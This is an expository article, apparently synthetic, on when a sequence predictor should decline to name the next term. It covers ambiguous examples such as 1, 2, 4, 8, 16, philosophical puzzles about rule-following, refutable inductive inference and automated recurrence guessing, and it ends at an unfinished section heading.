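# Declining to predict the next term of a sequence: when no exact rule fits or the fitting rules disagree

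## Why a finite list of terms does not fix the next one

Sequence extrapolation is the task of naming the term that follows a finite list of terms, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. It is common in intelligence tests and school homework, and programmers have written software to do it. One common design looks for an exact rule, meaning a procedure that reproduces every term on the list, and then runs that rule one step further. This can go wrong if no rule available to the program fits the list, or if several rules fit but give different next terms. In either case, the program can guess or give no answer.

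The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 can continue with 32 or 31, depending on the rule. Most people choose 32, because each term is twice the one before. The 31 comes from placing n points on a circle, joining every pair with a straight line, and counting the regions inside, with the points spaced so that no three lines cross at the same spot. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31. Jobbings (2008), in *Chords and regions*, tabulates the counts for one to five points and warns of the temptation to declare that the number of regions is always a power of 2.

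The reason is a short piece of counting. Start with one region. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every line it crosses inside the circle. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n,2) lines, and every set of four points produces exactly one crossing, so there are C(n,4) crossings. The total is

R(n) = C(n,4) + C(n,2) + 1,

which for six points is 15 + 15 + 1 = 31. An equivalent formula from Su, in *Misleading Sequence*, makes it easy to see why the match with doubling lasts for exactly five terms. R(n) is the sum of the first five entries in row n−1 of Pascal's triangle (counting the top row as row 0), and a whole row adds up to 2^(n−1). Rows 0 to 4 have at most five entries, so the sum takes in all of them. Row 5 has six entries, and the sum misses the last, which is a 1. After that the two sequences drift apart: 57 against 64, then 99 against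 128.

Accidents like this are common. Guy (1988) collected 35 patterns that appear in small cases, some of which fail in larger ones. He argued that such accidents happen because there "aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands" on them.

### Any number can come next

No accident is needed, though. For any number v whatever, there is a formula that starts 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and has v as its sixth term:

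R(n) + (v − 31)·C(n−1,5).

For n from 1 to 5 the added piece is zero, because five things can't be chosen from four or fewer. At n = 6 it equals v − 31, which changes the 31 to v. Setting v = 1000 gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 1000, 5871, and so on. These terms are all whole numbers, and the formula is as definite as the one for the circle. Setting v = 32 gives 32 and then 63, so even a sixth term of 32 would not establish that the sequence doubles.

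The same trick works on any list. The Math Doctors, a website that answers questions about school mathematics, apply it to 2, 5, 12, 23. The formula 2n² − 3n + 3 fits these terms and gives 38 as the fifth. Adding (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) to the formula keeps the four given terms but changes the fifth to 62. They conclude that such puzzles belong to psychology, since the solver has to guess what the setter found interesting. Mandel makes the same complaint in *Get the n-th term of a sequence*, remarking that the solver needs some telepathy.

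Rules that a schoolteacher might well set can also disagree about the next term, so dismissing formulas built to hit a chosen number as cheating does not solve the problem. The Math Doctors discuss the list 2, 8, 7, 28. If the rule alternates between multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1, the next term is 27. If the list interleaves two sequences with constant differences, 2, 7, 12, … and 8, 28, 48, …, the next term is 12. If the two interleaved sequences instead grow by a factor of 3.5 at each step, the next term is 24.5.

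### Three situations for a rule-based predictor

A *rule* is a procedure that gives every term of a sequence exactly, so "roughly doubles" is not a rule. The *rule set* is all the rules a system will consider. Learning theorists, who study inference from examples mathematically, call it a hypothesis class. The *surviving rules*, which they call the version space, are the rules in the set that reproduce every term seen so far. *Abstention*, or silence, means giving no next term, and is written ⊥. A *forecast* gives a probability for each possible next term, for instance 70% for 32 and 30% for 31.

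Suppose a system has only two rules, doubling from 1 and the circle count R(n), and names the next term only when all the rules that fit the terms so far agree on it.

| Terms seen | Doubling | Circle count | Situation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | fits, gives 16 | fits, gives 16 | survivors agree | 16 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | fits, gives 32 | fits, gives 31 | survivors disagree | ⊥ |
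| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 | does not fit | fits, gives 57 | survivors agree | 57 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 30 | does not fit | does not fit | no rule survives | ⊥ |

The top row shows that the system can predict the next term even when more than one rule fits. The four listed terms fit both of its rules, and both rules give the same next term.

The system made no prediction in two cases in the table, for different reasons that call for different remedies. When the surviving rules disagree, the list is too short to separate them, and one more term may do so. When no rule survives, more terms of the same sequence cannot help, because they cannot restore a rule that has already failed, but a larger rule set can. The list 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 30 counts the regions when the points on the circle are evenly spaced. With six points, three of the lines meet at the centre and one region disappears. The system made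 no prediction for this list because its rule set did not include that rule. Adding rules cannot resolve a disagreement, because the existing survivors remain and new ones may join them.

A user also learns something different from each kind of refusal. When the fitting rules disagree, the user still knows that the sixth term is 31 or 32, provided the true rule is in the rule set. The user has no candidates when no rule fits, but does learn that either the rule set lacks the true rule or someone copied a term wrongly. (The Math Doctors suspect a copying error in a reader's 0, 8, 27, which would be the cubes if the first term were 1.) A system that prints ⊥ in both cases doesn't give the user this information.

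Philosophers have debated a related distinction in people, between suspending judgment and merely lacking a belief. On an older view, which Roderick Chisholm held, withholding, or suspending, judgment about a claim is just believing neither the claim nor its negation. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, objects that this view implies that cavemen had suspended judgment about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson. Adding the requirement that the person has thought about the question does not solve the problem. Someone may start to consider a question, be interrupted, and forget it, and so have no belief either way without having suspended judgment. Friedman concludes that suspension is, or at least involves, a distinct attitude that represents the person's indecision about what is true.

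Some philosophers dispute this conclusion. In *Suspending is Believing*, Raleigh argues that the attitude is a belief, roughly the belief that one cannot yet tell. In *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, Guilielmo denies that suspension commits anyone to a stance and describes it as an inability to judge that results directly from examining the question. Even on Guilielmo's account, the examination must cause the lack of belief. The same requirement can apply to software even if programs have no attitudes. A ⊥ returned after a complete check gives information about the rules, but a blank screen left by a program that crashed or ran out of time halfway through its rule set does not.

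### Wittgenstein's pupil and Goodman's emeralds

Wittgenstein (1953) uses number series throughout *Philosophical Investigations*. In one passage, a person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another looks for the rule. The second person may try the formula n² + n − 1 and find that the next number confirms it, notice that the differences are 4, 6, 8, 10, or just feel that the series is easy and continue it. Wittgenstein asks what it means to understand the series, and he denies that having the formula come to mind is enough.

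Ginsborg's *Wittgenstein on going on* retells a later passage from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to write number series on request and shows competence for numbers up to 1000. Told to continue the "+2" series past that point, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that this is going on in the same way. This case is stranger than the circle and the powers of 2 because the teacher has stated the rule. Repeating the rule or the old examples does not help, since the pupil can interpret these in a deviant way too. Wittgenstein states, and then rejects, the resulting paradox that no rule could settle what to do, because "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule".

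Wittgenstein replies that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. There is a way of grasping a rule that is not another interpretation of it, and it shows in the practice of following the rule and going against it. The pupil's difficulty hardly arises in practice for a predictor that stores its rules as working code, though Wittgenstein would add that machine parts can bend, break or melt. He also denies that whoever continues a series must first have chosen among several readings of its beginning. A doubt was possible in certain circumstances, he says, but it does not follow that anyone doubted. This is a reason not to decline to predict whenever another continuation is conceivable, because another always is. A system should have a more specific ground for declining, and a reasonable candidate is a rival rule in its own rule set that fits every term.

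Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, a book of the 1950s, raises the difficulty for words instead of numbers. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Every one of them is also grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore fit the evidence equally well, and they part company over the first emerald that anyone examines after t. (No emerald has to change colour for this.)

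Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in it by defining a partner, "bleen", with the two colours swapped. For people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", green is the artificial notion, because they would define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The same can happen with sequences. Let "dripling" mean multiplying by 2 up to the fifth term and by 3 after that, and let "toubling" mean the same with the 2 and the 3 swapped. Dripling continues the list 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 48. Somebody who started with dripling and toubling as basic operations would have to describe ordinary doubling as dripling up to the fifth term and toubling after that, and might well find it contrived. Goodman proposed favouring the words that people have long used for successful predictions, which makes the choice depend on the history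 of those words rather than on the evidence about emeralds.

### Preferring the simplest rule

When the fitting rules disagree, most solvers choose the simplest. Eisele's *Number Series Solver for IQ Tests* describes a typical program, which tries rules from the simplest to the most elaborate and reports the first that reproduces every number exactly. If no rule does, the program says so and makes no prediction. The paper describes no check on whether a later rule also fits but gives a different next number, so when rules disagree, the program uses whichever comes first in the list.

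The order can change the answer. Eisele's list includes geometric sequences, in which each step multiplies by the same number, and polynomials up to the fourth degree. The circle count is a fourth-degree polynomial, and no polynomial of lower degree fits 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The Math Doctors point out that requiring the polynomial of lowest possible degree leaves only one correct answer. Here that answer is 31. Someone who judges simplicity by how short a rule is to state will say 32. Both answers come from preferring a simpler rule, and the five terms don't determine which measure of simplicity to use.

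Mathematicians have tried to remove the arbitrariness by measuring a rule's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program for it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Hernández-Orallo explains in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) that this measure differs between general-purpose programming languages by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as a program that translates one language into the other. For a list of five small numbers, a constant that large outweighs any difference in complexity between the rules. A language with dripling built in would rank dripling first, so Goodman's symmetry returns in the choice of language. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) concludes more generally that what counts as simple depends on one's perspective and prior beliefs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is more favorable to a formal measure, for use in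 universal Bayesian prediction, which weights all computable rules by simplicity instead of picking one. It also acknowledges that two people who interpret the principle the same way may reach different conclusions because their past experience differs.

Richard Swinburne holds, as an ultimate principle known before any experience, that "simplicity is evidence for truth". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes the passage and objects that it leaves "simplicity" undefined. A more modest defence of simplicity applies to puzzles. People who write aptitude tests favour simple rules, so a solver who favours them too will often be right. This argument relies on evidence about test writers, so it doesn't apply when the numbers come from somewhere else.

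*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues, without assuming that the truth is simple, that a learner who wants guarantees of predictive accuracy has to start from a simple class of hypotheses. Simplicity here is a property of the whole class, and the argument constrains what the learner assumes at the outset without directly favouring one hypothesis over another. Sterkenburg's sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), extends the argument to methods that trade fit against simplicity, and discusses how far the justification remains relative to the learner's chosen model. For the list 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the earlier argument is a reason to keep the rule set small before looking at any terms, but it gives no reason to prefer 32 to 31 if the set contains a rule for each and both rules fit the terms.

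Simplicity can also serve the more limited purpose of deciding which rival rules deserve attention. Hernández-Orallo's paper revives the C-test, a sequence test from 1998 whose questions had to be "unquestionable", meaning that all programs of nearly minimal length that reproduce the terms shown must give the same next term. The letters a, b, c, a pass because every short program that fits continues with b. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail because two programs of about equal length disagree. If the nth letter appears n times, the next letter is c, but if a appears once and every later letter appears twice, it is d. The new version, which tests AI models, sets the margin above the minimum length at the length of the shortest exception clause, so that "the same rule, except for 1000 in sixth place" does not count as a rival. A test designer can discard an ambiguous question like a, b, b, c, c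 or show more letters, and a predictor can apply the same check and answer ⊥.

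## Choosing a set of rules that the data can rule out

A system can report that no rule fits only if some lists fit none of its rules. If the rules include all polynomials, every list fits one, because any n terms lie on a polynomial of degree at most n − 1. A polynomial that fits every given term can still predict the next one badly. In the doubling sequence, the lowest-degree polynomial through 1, 2 gives 3 as the next term, the one through 1, 2, 4 gives 7, and the one through 1, 2, 4, 8 gives 15. When 16 is added to the list, the prediction is 31, the same as in the circle count. After n terms, the prediction is always 2^n − 1, one less than the correct 2^n.

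Limiting the degree of the polynomials lets the data rule out the whole set. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most d passes through any d + 1 terms, so the earliest term that can rule out the set is term d + 2. For example, if d = 2, only one polynomial in the set fits 1, 2, 4, and it gives 7 as the next term. If the fourth term is 8, no polynomial in the set fits. Repeated subtraction is enough to check this. The differences between neighbouring terms of 1, 2, 4, 8 are 1, 2, 4, the differences of those are 1, 2, and the difference of those is 1. For a polynomial of degree at most 2, the last difference would be 0.

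Term d + 2 may also agree by luck. For example, the list 1, 2, 3, …, 100, 0 follows a straight line for its first hundred terms. But every sequence outside the set eventually stops fitting, because its first d + 1 terms determine a single polynomial in the set, and the sequence must differ from that polynomial at some later term. A refutable set need not be small, since there are infinitely many polynomials of degree at most 2.

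The mathematical study of these questions starts from identification in the limit, a model that Gold published in 1967. In this model, as Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) describe it in *Learning Recursive Functions*, a learner receives the terms one at a time and names a rule after each. It succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, it always names the same correct rule. It succeeds on a rule set if it succeeds on every sequence that the set generates. Nobody has to know when the learner has reached that point, and there may be no algorithm that could tell, as Case, Jain and Ngo Manguelle (1994) note in *Refinements of Inductive Inference by Popperian and Reliable Machines*. The model also gives no guarantee for a sequence whose rule is not in the set.

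### Machines that can give up on a rule set

*Inductive Inference Machines That Can Refute Hypothesis Spaces* (Mukouchi and Arikawa, 1993) deals with the case where the true hypothesis is not in the set a learning program searches. Theories of learning usually assume that it is, but in scientific discovery by computer the data come first and nobody can guarantee this. If the true hypothesis is missing, most learning programs search forever, and the people running them usually can't tell when to stop. Mukouchi and Arikawa call this the most crucial problem in building discovery systems. One of their own programs had quickly found simple and accurate hypotheses in molecular biology, but it had no means of stopping if there were none to find. "We were lucky", they write, because the hypotheses happened to lie in the sets they had supplied.

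The philosopher Karl Popper held that observation can refute a scientific theory but never verify it. Mukouchi and Arikawa apply the demand for refutability to a whole set of theories. Their machine reads facts and from time to time outputs a hypothesis, or announces that it has refuted the set and stops. It *refutably infers* a set if its hypotheses settle on a correct one for every target in the set, and if it announces a refutation after finitely many facts for every target outside the set. The user can then wait for the result and supply another set if the first one fails. Without this ability, they say, a machine can only assist in discovery, since someone has to keep checking whether it is still searching.

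The targets in their paper are sets of strings, which they call concepts, and each fact states whether a particular string belongs. A sequence of 0s and 1s carries the same information if its nth term is 1 when the nth string belongs and 0 when it does not. Put in terms of sequences, their main theorem gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient:

- Every sequence outside the set has a finite beginning that no rule in the set reproduces.
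- A program can decide, for any finite list, whether some rule in the set reproduces it.

Given both, the machine is easy to build. After each new term, it runs the deciding program, refutes the set if the answer is no, and otherwise passes the term to an ordinary learner. It therefore refutes the set at the first term after which no rule in the set fits.

The first condition fails for any set that contains all nonempty finite concepts, and Mukouchi and Arikawa conclude that no machine can refutably infer such a set. The sequences corresponding to these concepts have at least one 1, but only finitely many. Any finite list of 0s and 1s can begin such a sequence, because we can add a 1 if the list has none and then continue with 0s forever. The alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has infinitely many 1s, so it is not one of these sequences, but no finite part of it shows this.

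Capping the number of 1s can make a set refutable, depending on how the cap is worded. A fourth 1 refutes the set of sequences with at most three 1s. The set of sequences with exactly three 1s is smaller but not refutable. A sequence with two 1s followed by endless 0s lies outside it, but a third 1 might always still come, so the data never rule the set out. Mukouchi and Arikawa give both examples, for concepts with at most n members and with exactly n, and observe that removing rules from a refutable set can leave a set that is not refutable.

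### Limits that still leave a rich set

Some nontrivial sets are refutable too. Mukouchi and Arikawa's main positive result concerns elementary formal systems, which are short lists of axioms for deriving strings. For example, the two axioms "ab is in the language" and "if x is in the language, so is axb" generate ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. A system is *length-bounded* if the conclusion of an axiom is never shorter than its premises put together. With no limit on the number of axioms, length-bounded systems define all the context-sensitive languages, a large class from the theory of grammars. That class isn't refutable, because it includes every nonempty finite language. But for any fixed n, the set of languages defined by length-bounded systems with at most n axioms is refutable.

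The proof is by induction on the number of axioms. Suppose the facts have already contradicted every system with fewer than m axioms, and consider a system with m axioms, one of which has a conclusion longer than every string known so far to belong to the language. That axiom cannot have helped to derive any of those strings, so the other m − 1 axioms still derive them all, and they derive nothing that the full system did not. If the full system fitted the facts, the smaller one would fit them too, but it has already failed. This rules out every system with such an axiom. Apart from differences in the naming of symbols, only finitely many systems with m axioms remain, and the machine tests them one at a time until facts have contradicted them all. When it has gone through all the systems with up to n axioms, it announces refutation.

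Most scientific laws are functions, such as F = ma, and not languages. Miyahara (1995) made this point in *Refutable Inference of Functions Computed by Loop Programs* and asked which limits make a set of functions refutable. The paper studies a very simple programming language whose programs can copy a number, set it to 0, add 1 to it, or repeat a block of instructions a number of times that is fixed on entering the block. The obvious limit is on how deeply the loops nest. Programs with no loops give a refutable set, but they can compute only a constant, or one of the inputs plus a constant. Programs with unnested loops can output 1 on any finite set of inputs and 0 on all others, so they don't give a refutable set, even if each program is limited to one loop.

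Miyahara found a workable limit by writing the same functions in another way. Addition, subtraction of 1, a test for zero, and division or remainder by fixed numbers are enough to build any function that unnested loops can compute. The limit allows at most c subtractions and requires the product of all the fixed divisors to be at most d. The resulting set is refutable, and every function that unnested loops compute belongs to such a set for some c and d. The two numbers limit how long a function can behave irregularly before it settles into a pattern of equal steps. For functions of one input, the first (c + 3)d values leave at most (c + 1)d candidates. With c = 2 and d = 3, that means 15 values and at most 9 candidates. Further values remove candidates until one or none is left, and if the last one later fails, the machine refutes the set.

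The two limits on the same programs had very different effects. A cap on nesting still allows any finite number of exceptions, and a rule with no limit on its exceptions can fit anything. The cap on subtractions and divisors restricts the exceptions.

### Three kinds of refusal

A machine that refutes a set in Mukouchi and Arikawa's sense does so once and stops. Jain, Kinber and colleagues (2001), in *Refutable Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, compare this with two weaker arrangements. After each term, their machines output either a rule or a special symbol meaning that they cannot learn the sequence. This symbol is a *refusal*, which differs from staying silent when the surviving rules disagree. The machine must either learn or refuse every sequence that a computer program can generate.

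| Kind of refusal | Output on a sequence that the machine does not learn | Example of a set that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Final | at some point the machine refuses, and it never offers a rule again | polynomials of degree at most d |
| Eventual | the machine may switch between rules and refusals, but only finitely often, and it ends in refusal | positive numbers for a while, then 0 for ever |
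| Recurrent | the machine refuses infinitely often, perhaps with rules in between | any numbers for a while, then 0 for ever |

All three guarantee that if the machine's output settles on a rule, that rule is correct, whatever the sequence. Recurrent refusal is equivalent to an older notion, *reliable identification*, which requires only that a machine never settle on a wrong rule. Mukouchi and Arikawa show that every set of the sort they study allows reliable identification when the facts cover both members and non-members, even the sets that no machine can refute. But when the correct rule is missing from the set, a reliable machine just keeps changing its guess, without signaling that the rule is missing.

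The kinds of refusal also differ in what a user can do with them. Jain and colleagues expect a user who learns of a failure to modify the machine, change the set of hypotheses or ask for less. The user can do this as soon as a final refusal appears, but an eventual refusal may be withdrawn at the next term, and the user can't tell whether it will stand.

A machine with final refusal also has eventual refusal, and one with eventual refusal also has recurrent refusal. Neither converse holds, so machines with the weaker kinds of refusal can handle strictly more sets.

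The first example is the set of sequences that consist of positive numbers for a while and then 0 forever, such as 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 0, 0, 0, …. Eventual refusal is easy here. The machine refuses while every term is positive, switches to the rule "0 from here on" at the first 0, and goes back to refusing permanently if a positive number appears later. Final refusal is impossible. Any list of positive numbers could still be followed by 0s forever, so the machine could never refuse while the terms stay positive. It would then have to learn every computable sequence of positive numbers, which no machine can do.

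The reason is an argument that also separates the second kind of refusal from the third. Call a set *initially complete* if every finite list is the beginning of some sequence in it. The polynomials are an example, and so are the sequences that end in 0s after any beginning at all. Final refusal is plainly out of the question for such a set, since any list that the machine refused could still grow into a member. For eventual refusal the argument takes a few steps:

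1. Take any finite list. Some longer list that starts with it must make the machine change its output. Otherwise the machine would give the same output for every continuation and could be right about at most one of them, while the set contains several.
2. Search for such a longer list, then extend that one in the same way, and keep going.
3. A program can carry out this search, so the endless list that results is a computable sequence.
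4. On this sequence the machine changes its output infinitely often. It settles neither on a rule nor on refusal, which breaks the requirement.

If one uses only positive numbers in the search, the same steps show that no machine learns every computable sequence of positive numbers.

Recurrent refusal is still possible for the set of all polynomials because it allows endless changes of rule. A machine can use the lowest-degree polynomial that fits and refuse for one step whenever a new term forces a change. The changes eventually stop if the sequence is polynomial but continue forever on the powers of 2. However, a polynomial of degree 19 matches the first twenty powers of 2 and produces the same refusals up to that point, so someone who has to act after six or twenty terms learns almost nothing from the refusals.

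Jain and colleagues also relax Mukouchi and Arikawa's definition by letting the machine learn sequences outside the set it was built for. A machine built for the sequences with exactly three 1s can then also learn those with fewer than three, and refuse at the fourth 1. More generally, suppose every beginning of some computable sequence is also the beginning of a different sequence in the set. A machine with final refusal can never refuse that computable sequence, so it must learn it. A designer who finds that a set isn't refutable should therefore check whether it lacks such sequences, since adding them may make the set refutable.

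Another relaxation, which Jain and colleagues credit to Lange and Watson, applies to learning languages. The machine has to refuse only when the examples seen so far already exclude every language in the set. A sequence predictor could likewise report "no rule fits" only when a finite list establishes it. With the rule set "exactly three 1s", it would refuse at a fourth 1 but would never refuse a sequence containing only two. Every refusal would still be correct, but the user could no longer be sure of eventually finding out that the rule set is wrong.

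### Waiting to give one final guess

Gold also defined a stricter form of success, now called *finite identification*. The machine waits until it is ready, then names one rule and may never revise it. If the true rule is in the set, the rule it names must be correct.

Finite identification can be possible where refutation is not, and the other way round. The set of sequences with exactly three 1s permits only finite identification. The machine waits for the third 1 and then outputs the positions of all three. The set of sequences with at most three 1s permits only refutation. After two 1s, the machine can't safely give an answer, because a third may follow. Polynomials of degree at most d permit both. After d + 1 terms, the machine can output the only polynomial left, and it can refute the set if a later term disagrees.

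Finite identification gives no protection when the rule set lacks the true rule. Mukouchi and Arikawa introduce their comparison by asking what to do about facts that contradict a finitely inferred hypothesis. The definition doesn't cover this case, since the machine has already used its one guess. The user can't detect the missing rule before the guess either. On a sequence with two 1s and then only 0s, a machine waiting for the third 1 waits forever, and the user can't tell whether that 1 is merely late.

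Jain and colleagues give an extreme example. They number all computer programs and take the set of sequences of 0s and 1s in which the position of the first 1 is the number of a program that generates the whole sequence. A machine can finitely identify any sequence in this set by waiting for the first 1 and reading off the program. Yet they prove that no machine can learn the set with even recurrent refusal. A machine could run the program and compare its output with the terms as they arrive, but for a sequence outside the set, the program may run for ever without producing its next term, so no contradiction appears. A rule set that admits arbitrary programs has this difficulty whatever its size, which is why the second of Mukouchi and Arikawa's conditions requires a check that always finishes.

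### How wide to make the set

The more lists a set of rules can fit, the less often the data can rule out the whole set. There are 100,000 lists of five digits from 0 to 9. Straight lines fit only 26 of them, so a system limited to straight lines would report "no rule fits" for nearly every list, often when a slightly more elaborate rule had produced the list. Polynomials of degree at most 3 fit at most 10,000, because the first four digits determine the fifth. Polynomials of degree at most 4 fit all 100,000, so a system that allowed them could never report "no rule fits" after five terms.

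Mukouchi and Arikawa describe the same tension between making the set large, so that it has a chance of containing the truth, and keeping it small, so that the search is efficient. Combining sets relieves this tension only in part. Jain and colleagues show that if each of two sets permits final refusal, so does their union, since a machine can work with the first set until it refuses and then turn to the second. This extends to any finite number of sets, but not always to infinitely many. For any fixed n, the polynomials of degree at most n form a refutable set, but the polynomials of all degrees together do not, so a designer has to choose a maximum degree, which the theorems do not determine.

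Any limit on the set of rules may exclude some simple ones. For example, no polynomial of degree at most 4 fits the terms 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, although doubling is one of the easiest rules to state. Limiting the set to linear recurrences instead would include doubling. In a linear recurrence, each term is a sum of fixed multiples of a set number of terms just before it. Recurrences that use at most five previous terms include both doubling and the circle count, and a test from linear algebra can still refute them. They exclude the prime numbers, which follow no linear recurrence of any length.

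## Checking whether any exact rule fits

Computer algebra systems test linear recurrences all together by treating the multipliers as unknowns and solving for them, a method mathematicians call automated guessing. A program can't try them one at a time because there are infinitely many, even among those that use a single previous term. If the method finds no recurrence, that can amount to a proof that none up to a certain size fits the list.

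The method also handles recurrences whose multipliers change with the position n. For example, n! is n times the previous factorial. In *Some D-Finite and Some Possibly D-Finite Sequences in the OEIS*, Kauers and Koutschan (2023) cite estimates that about a quarter of the sequences in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) follow a recurrence whose multipliers are polynomials in n. The OEIS, a public database, held more than 360,000 sequences at the time.

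### From terms to equations

The user first chooses the order r, which is how many terms back the recurrence reaches, and the degree d, which is the highest power of n that a multiplier may contain. The example below runs the search on the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, which count the ways to arrange n pairs of brackets so that they match, with r = 1, d = 1 and a_0 as the first term.

1. Write the recurrence with unknown coefficients: (p + qn)·a_n + (s + tn)·a_{n+1} = 0. In general there are (r+1)(d+1) unknowns, here four.
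2. Put in the known terms for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The four equations are p + s = 0, (p + q) + 2(s + t) = 0, 2(p + 2q) + 5(s + 2t) = 0, and 5(p + 3q) + 14(s + 3t) = 0.
3. Solve them. The first three give p = −2t, q = −4t and s = 2t. Setting t = 1 turns the recurrence into (n + 2)·a_{n+1} = (4n + 2)·a_n. Any other nonzero t only multiplies both sides by a constant.
4. The fourth equation now reads −70 + 70 = 0, so the recurrence fits all five terms. At n = 4 it becomes 6·a_5 = 18 × 14, and the next term is 42.

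If the fifth term is 15 instead of 14, the fourth equation becomes −70 + 75 = 0, which is false. The system's only solution then sets all four unknowns to zero, so no recurrence of order 1 and degree at most 1 fits 1, 1, 2, 5, 15. These are the first Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide n objects into groups.

Such a proof needs enough terms. The terms a_0 to a_N give N − r + 1 equations, and a system of this kind with fewer equations than unknowns always has a nonzero solution. Kauers and Koutschan (2022), in *Guessing with Little Data*, therefore note that a search can end in "no recurrence found" only if

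(r + 1)(d + 2) ≤ N + 2.

Subtracting r + 1 from both sides shows that the condition requires at least as many equations as unknowns. The five Catalan numbers meet it with 6 on each side. With only four terms, the search would have found a recurrence whatever the terms were.

The proof covers only the chosen order and degree. Yurkevich (2022), in *The art of algorithmic guessing in gfun*, mentions that the function e^(e^x − 1) satisfies no linear differential equation with polynomial coefficients. Its power series encodes the Bell numbers, so they satisfy no linear recurrence with polynomial coefficients, of any order or degree. No finite list of terms could show this, because some recurrence of large enough order or degree always fits the list.

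Order and degree also trade off, so a search that sets either too low can miss a recurrence. *The first descent in a standard Young tableau of shape (n,n,n)* (2026) gives a sequence for which a recurrence of degree 3 needs order at least 3, while one of degree 4 needs only order 2. Yurkevich describes the usual solution, in which the program starts at order 1 and raises the order step by step, lowering the degree each time so that the equations always slightly outnumber the unknowns.

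Large searches take a shortcut that preserves proofs of absence. For Blümlein, Kauers and colleagues (2009), in *Determining the closed forms of the O(a_s^3) anomalous dimensions*, the hardest problem, from particle physics, needed 5,114 terms and led to a recurrence of order 35 with multipliers of degree up to 938. Writing out the full system would have taken about 11 terabytes of memory. They reduced the work by choosing a smaller system and solving it modulo a prime number p, which means keeping only remainders after division by p. If an exact recurrence exists, its remainders solve the reduced system too, and they are not all zero once the recurrence is in lowest terms. So if the reduced system has no nonzero solution, neither has the original. (This requires that p divide none of the denominators in the data.)

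A rule can fit a sequence modulo a prime without fitting the sequence itself. Modulo 7, the list 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 39 becomes 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 4, which doubling fits, but in the original list doubling 16 gives 32, not 39. Blümlein and colleagues therefore combined results for several primes until the reconstructed recurrence matched the original data.

### The circle count, order by order

Now suppose the multipliers are constants and the newest term has coefficient 1:

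a_n = c_1·a_{n−1} + c_2·a_{n−2} + … + c_r·a_{n−r}.

For the circle count 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, orders 1 to 4 all fail.

| Order | What an earlier term requires | What the recurrence gives for the sixth term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c_1 = 2 | 16c_1 = 32 |
| 2 | 2c_1 + c_2 = 4 | 16c_1 + 8c_2 = 32 |
| 3 | 4c_1 + 2c_2 + c_3 = 8 | 16c_1 + 8c_2 + 4c_3 = 32 |
| 4 | 8c_1 + 4c_2 + 2c_3 + c_4 = 16 | 16c_1 + 8c_2 + 4c_3 + 2c_4 = 32 |

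The first five terms double each time, so the numbers used to calculate the sixth term are twice those used to calculate the fifth. The sixth term is therefore twice the fifth in every row, whatever the coefficients are.

At order 5, the coefficients have to satisfy only one equation, 16c_1 + 8c_2 + 4c_3 + 2c_4 + c_5 = 31, which has infinitely many solutions. The seventh term would be 31c_1 + 16c_2 + 8c_3 + 4c_4 + 2c_5, which equals 62 − c_1, as doubling the equation and subtracting c_1 shows. Since c_1 can be any number, so can the seventh term. The coefficients 5, −10, 10, −5, 1 give 57, which is the next circle count. Making all five coefficients 1, so that each term is the sum of the five before it, gives 61. Determining the five coefficients takes ten terms of the circle count, so the eleventh is the first that can be used to check them.

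Fixing the coefficient of the newest term at 1 rules out recurrences where that coefficient is 0, which cannot predict the next term. Without this requirement, a recurrence of order 2 has the form q_0·a_n + q_1·a_{n−1} + q_2·a_{n−2} = 0, and the six terms give four equations for three unknowns. Such a system normally has no nonzero solution, but q_0 = 0, q_1 = 1, q_2 = −2 satisfies all four equations. This solution means only that each term is twice the one before it, which is true of the first five terms. The sixth term, 31, has no effect because it is multiplied by 0.

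Counting equations can also wrongly suggest that the search must find a usable recurrence. At order 3 there are three equations for four unknowns, so a nonzero solution must exist. But every solution has a zero leading coefficient, so no usable recurrence of order 3 fits. A program has to check the solutions and keep only those that determine a next term.

When the leading coefficient is a polynomial in n, it may be zero at only a few positions. In a 2023 search, Kauers and Koutschan found a recurrence for the OEIS sequence A187990 in which both sides have the factor (n − 26)(n − 27). At those two positions the recurrence becomes 0 = 0, so it places no condition on a_27. An isolated exception seemed implausible, but instead of rejecting the recurrence, they derived a formula directly from the sequence's definition and found that the OEIS listed a_27 as 9168 when the correct value is 9256.

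Equations that multiply terms together can also fit a sequence without determining its next term. *D-Algebraic Guessing* (Teguia Tabuguia, 2025), which describes a method for finding such equations, gives the example s_{n+1}·s_n = 0. The coefficients of the sine's power series satisfy it because every other coefficient is zero, but after a zero the equation allows any next term. Teguia Tabuguia requires an equation to determine every term from some position on.

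### Guarding against accidental fits

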